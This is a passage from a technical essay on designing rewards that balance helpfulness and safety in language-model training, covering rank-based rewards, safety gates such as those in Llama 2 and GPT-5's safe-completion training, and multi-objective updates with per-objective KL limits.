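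They found no reliable difference in performance between the choices of h. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat its starting point 52 to 70% of the time when trained on the plain win rate and 55 to 70% of the time when trained on the ordinary reward, depending on β. Each run's success at minimising its own training loss predicted its win rate better than h or β did. A developer who wants a bounded reward for safety reasons probably sacrifices little performance by choosing one, though results this noisy could hide a modest drop.

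### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the strength of a preference. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three answers that deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1. Swapping the first two is a worse mistake than swapping the last two, but a ranking puts both pairs one place apart. Ranking answers against references recovers some of this information if several references fall in the larger gap, but it can mislead when the references are nearly identical. If all the references score between 1.0 and 1.4, an answer at 1.5 gets a rank of 1 and an answer at 0.9 gets 0, although the difference in score may be noise. With λ at 0.6, the difference in rank would be enough to outweigh the penalty for a violation. Normalising within groups of sampled answers amplifies small differences in a similar way.

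Ranks are also less accurate with few references. The lead of one answer over another is the share of references that fall between them. If the true lead is 0.4, the standard error of its estimate is 0.17 with eight references and 0.05 with 100. At a β of 0.1, errors of those sizes change the exponent by 1.7 and 0.5. A λ below 1 therefore needs far more references than the eight that were enough for RRC's chat results. The cap for a λ above 1 holds with any number of references.

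Once an answer beats every reference, further improvement doesn't increase its reward. An answer better than 95% of the starting model's output beats all of eight references 66% of the time, but all of 100 references less than 1% of the time. Matrenok and colleagues saw a form of this problem when their training answers came from a stronger model. Extra references hardly helped, because most of the answers scored near or above the top of the reference range. If all the sampled answers reach a rank of 1, the penalty is the only signal left. Stronger references restore the quality signal but lower every existing rank, so the developer would have to choose a λ below 1 again.

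Training the opponent along with the model avoids saturation, and Zhang and Ranganath describe games of this kind. But an unchanged answer's score then falls as the opponent improves, which is a drawback for a penalty. Wang and colleagues prefer fixed anchors for this reason.

A judge that compares pairs may also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranking answers by their wins against references still produces an order, but the order depends on the references. If six of ten references resemble B, two resemble A and two resemble C, the ranks are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. If six resemble C, two resemble A and two resemble B, then B has the highest rank and A the lowest. When sampled answers compete with one another, RRC breaks these cycles by prioritizing the verdicts with the clearest majorities. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.6 points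 with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger.

Ranks also don't help when retraining changes the order of the answers. An answer's rank moves by at most the share of its comparisons that flip. If a tenth of the comparisons flip for each answer, the unsafe answer's lead of 0.4 could grow to 0.6 and cancel a λ of 0.6. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) has supporting lemmas that turn a bound on how often two reward models disagree about pairs into a bound on the difference in win rate. Such disagreement can be large, as it was between Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models with different pretraining seeds.

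### Gates and strict priority

A gate rewards quality only in answers that pass a safety test. In the strictest version, a safe answer receives its rank u and every unsafe answer receives the same negative number. This differs from a penalty above 1 when all the sampled answers are unsafe. The penalty preserves their quality ranks, so training favours the best-written unsafe answer. The gate gives them all the same reward, so it favours neither better-written answers nor less harmful ones.

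*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes an early gate in a large system that switched between two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged for likely unsafe content or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardised it to balance it with the KL penalty.

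This switch did not give safety strict priority. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.10 would receive 0.10, while a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would receive 0.05. The threshold also flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers on Meta's test set, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

A gate still has a calibration problem, but it is now in the threshold. A threshold score of 0.15 corresponds to a raw safety reward of −1.73. If a retrain multiplies the raw rewards by 1.6, the gate catches every answer that used to score below 0.25. If the retrain halves them, it catches only those that used to score below 0.03. A change in offset also shifts the boundary. A gate therefore needs a test with a fixed meaning, such as a written rule or a classifier that the developer checks against the same labelled answers after each retrain.

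OpenAI used a softer gate for GPT-5, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A serious violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, while a borderline one keeps part of its reward. The helpfulness score also credits refusals that include an explanation and safe alternatives, so the model can get a good reward without complying.

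High helpfulness can still outweigh a mild safety violation. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 scores 0.45, which beats a fully safe answer with h = 0.4. As with any such product, shifting the helpfulness scores can reverse the result. Using ranks for h would prevent that as long as the order of the helpfulness scores stayed the same, but the grading of s would still need to stay constant.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse or comply and the other with the new method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They judged the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other's in 30%. The new model's failures tended to be less severe, with a third fewer answers rated clearly unsafe. However, an automatic grader found slightly more violations in the new model's answers to malicious requests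 for illicit help. The method changed both the reward and the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

### Limiting how far each objective moves the model

Setting a safety threshold in advance can be hard. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot whose designer can't know how much effort its motors will need. They let the designer state how much influence each objective has on training instead. For helpfulness and safety in a language model, one update would go as follows:

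1. For each objective k, find the distribution over answers that most improves its reward r_k, subject to an average KL divergence of at most ε_k from the current model.
2. Train the model towards the average of these distributions, with a further limit on the total change.

The distribution in step 1 has the form

q_k(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r_k(x, y) / η_k),

where the algorithm chooses η_k to meet the limit ε_k. If a retrain multiplies r_k by 1.6, an η_k that is 1.6 times as large gives exactly the same distribution and so exactly the same divergence. The algorithm finds that value by itself, and the stretch has no effect. Prompt offsets cancel, as they do in ordinary training.

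Suppose the current model complies with the dangerous request 20% of the time, and ε is 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.04 for safety. Compliance is then 25.8% under the helpfulness distribution and 9.6% under the safety distribution, for an average of 17.7%. Repeated updates lower compliance to about 2.5%, where the two objectives balance. These figures don't depend on the scale of either reward.

The researchers tested the method on simulated and real robots. In a small problem with three actions, they multiplied one objective's rewards by 20. Ordinary weighted sums then favoured that objective even when the weights were meant to favour the other, while the new method's choices did not change. In a simulated running task, they multiplied the energy-use penalty by ten. The weighted sums no longer produced fast runners, but the new method still did.

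The limits ε_k set how much influence each objective has, not how much quality should offset a given harm. An objective uses its full influence even when its rewards hardly differ. If the answers are almost equally helpful, η for helpfulness becomes very small and training follows whatever differences remain, including noise. If violations are rare, the safety objective uses its whole allowance on the few prompts where they occur.

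The method also uses one η_k for all prompts, so it corrects only a change in reward scale that all prompts share. If retraining the reward model widens margins on dangerous requests and narrows them on medical questions, the helpfulness objective's influence shifts toward the dangerous requests. Replacing the helpfulness rewards with ranks before step 1 would prevent this shift, provided the retrained model still put the answers in the same order.
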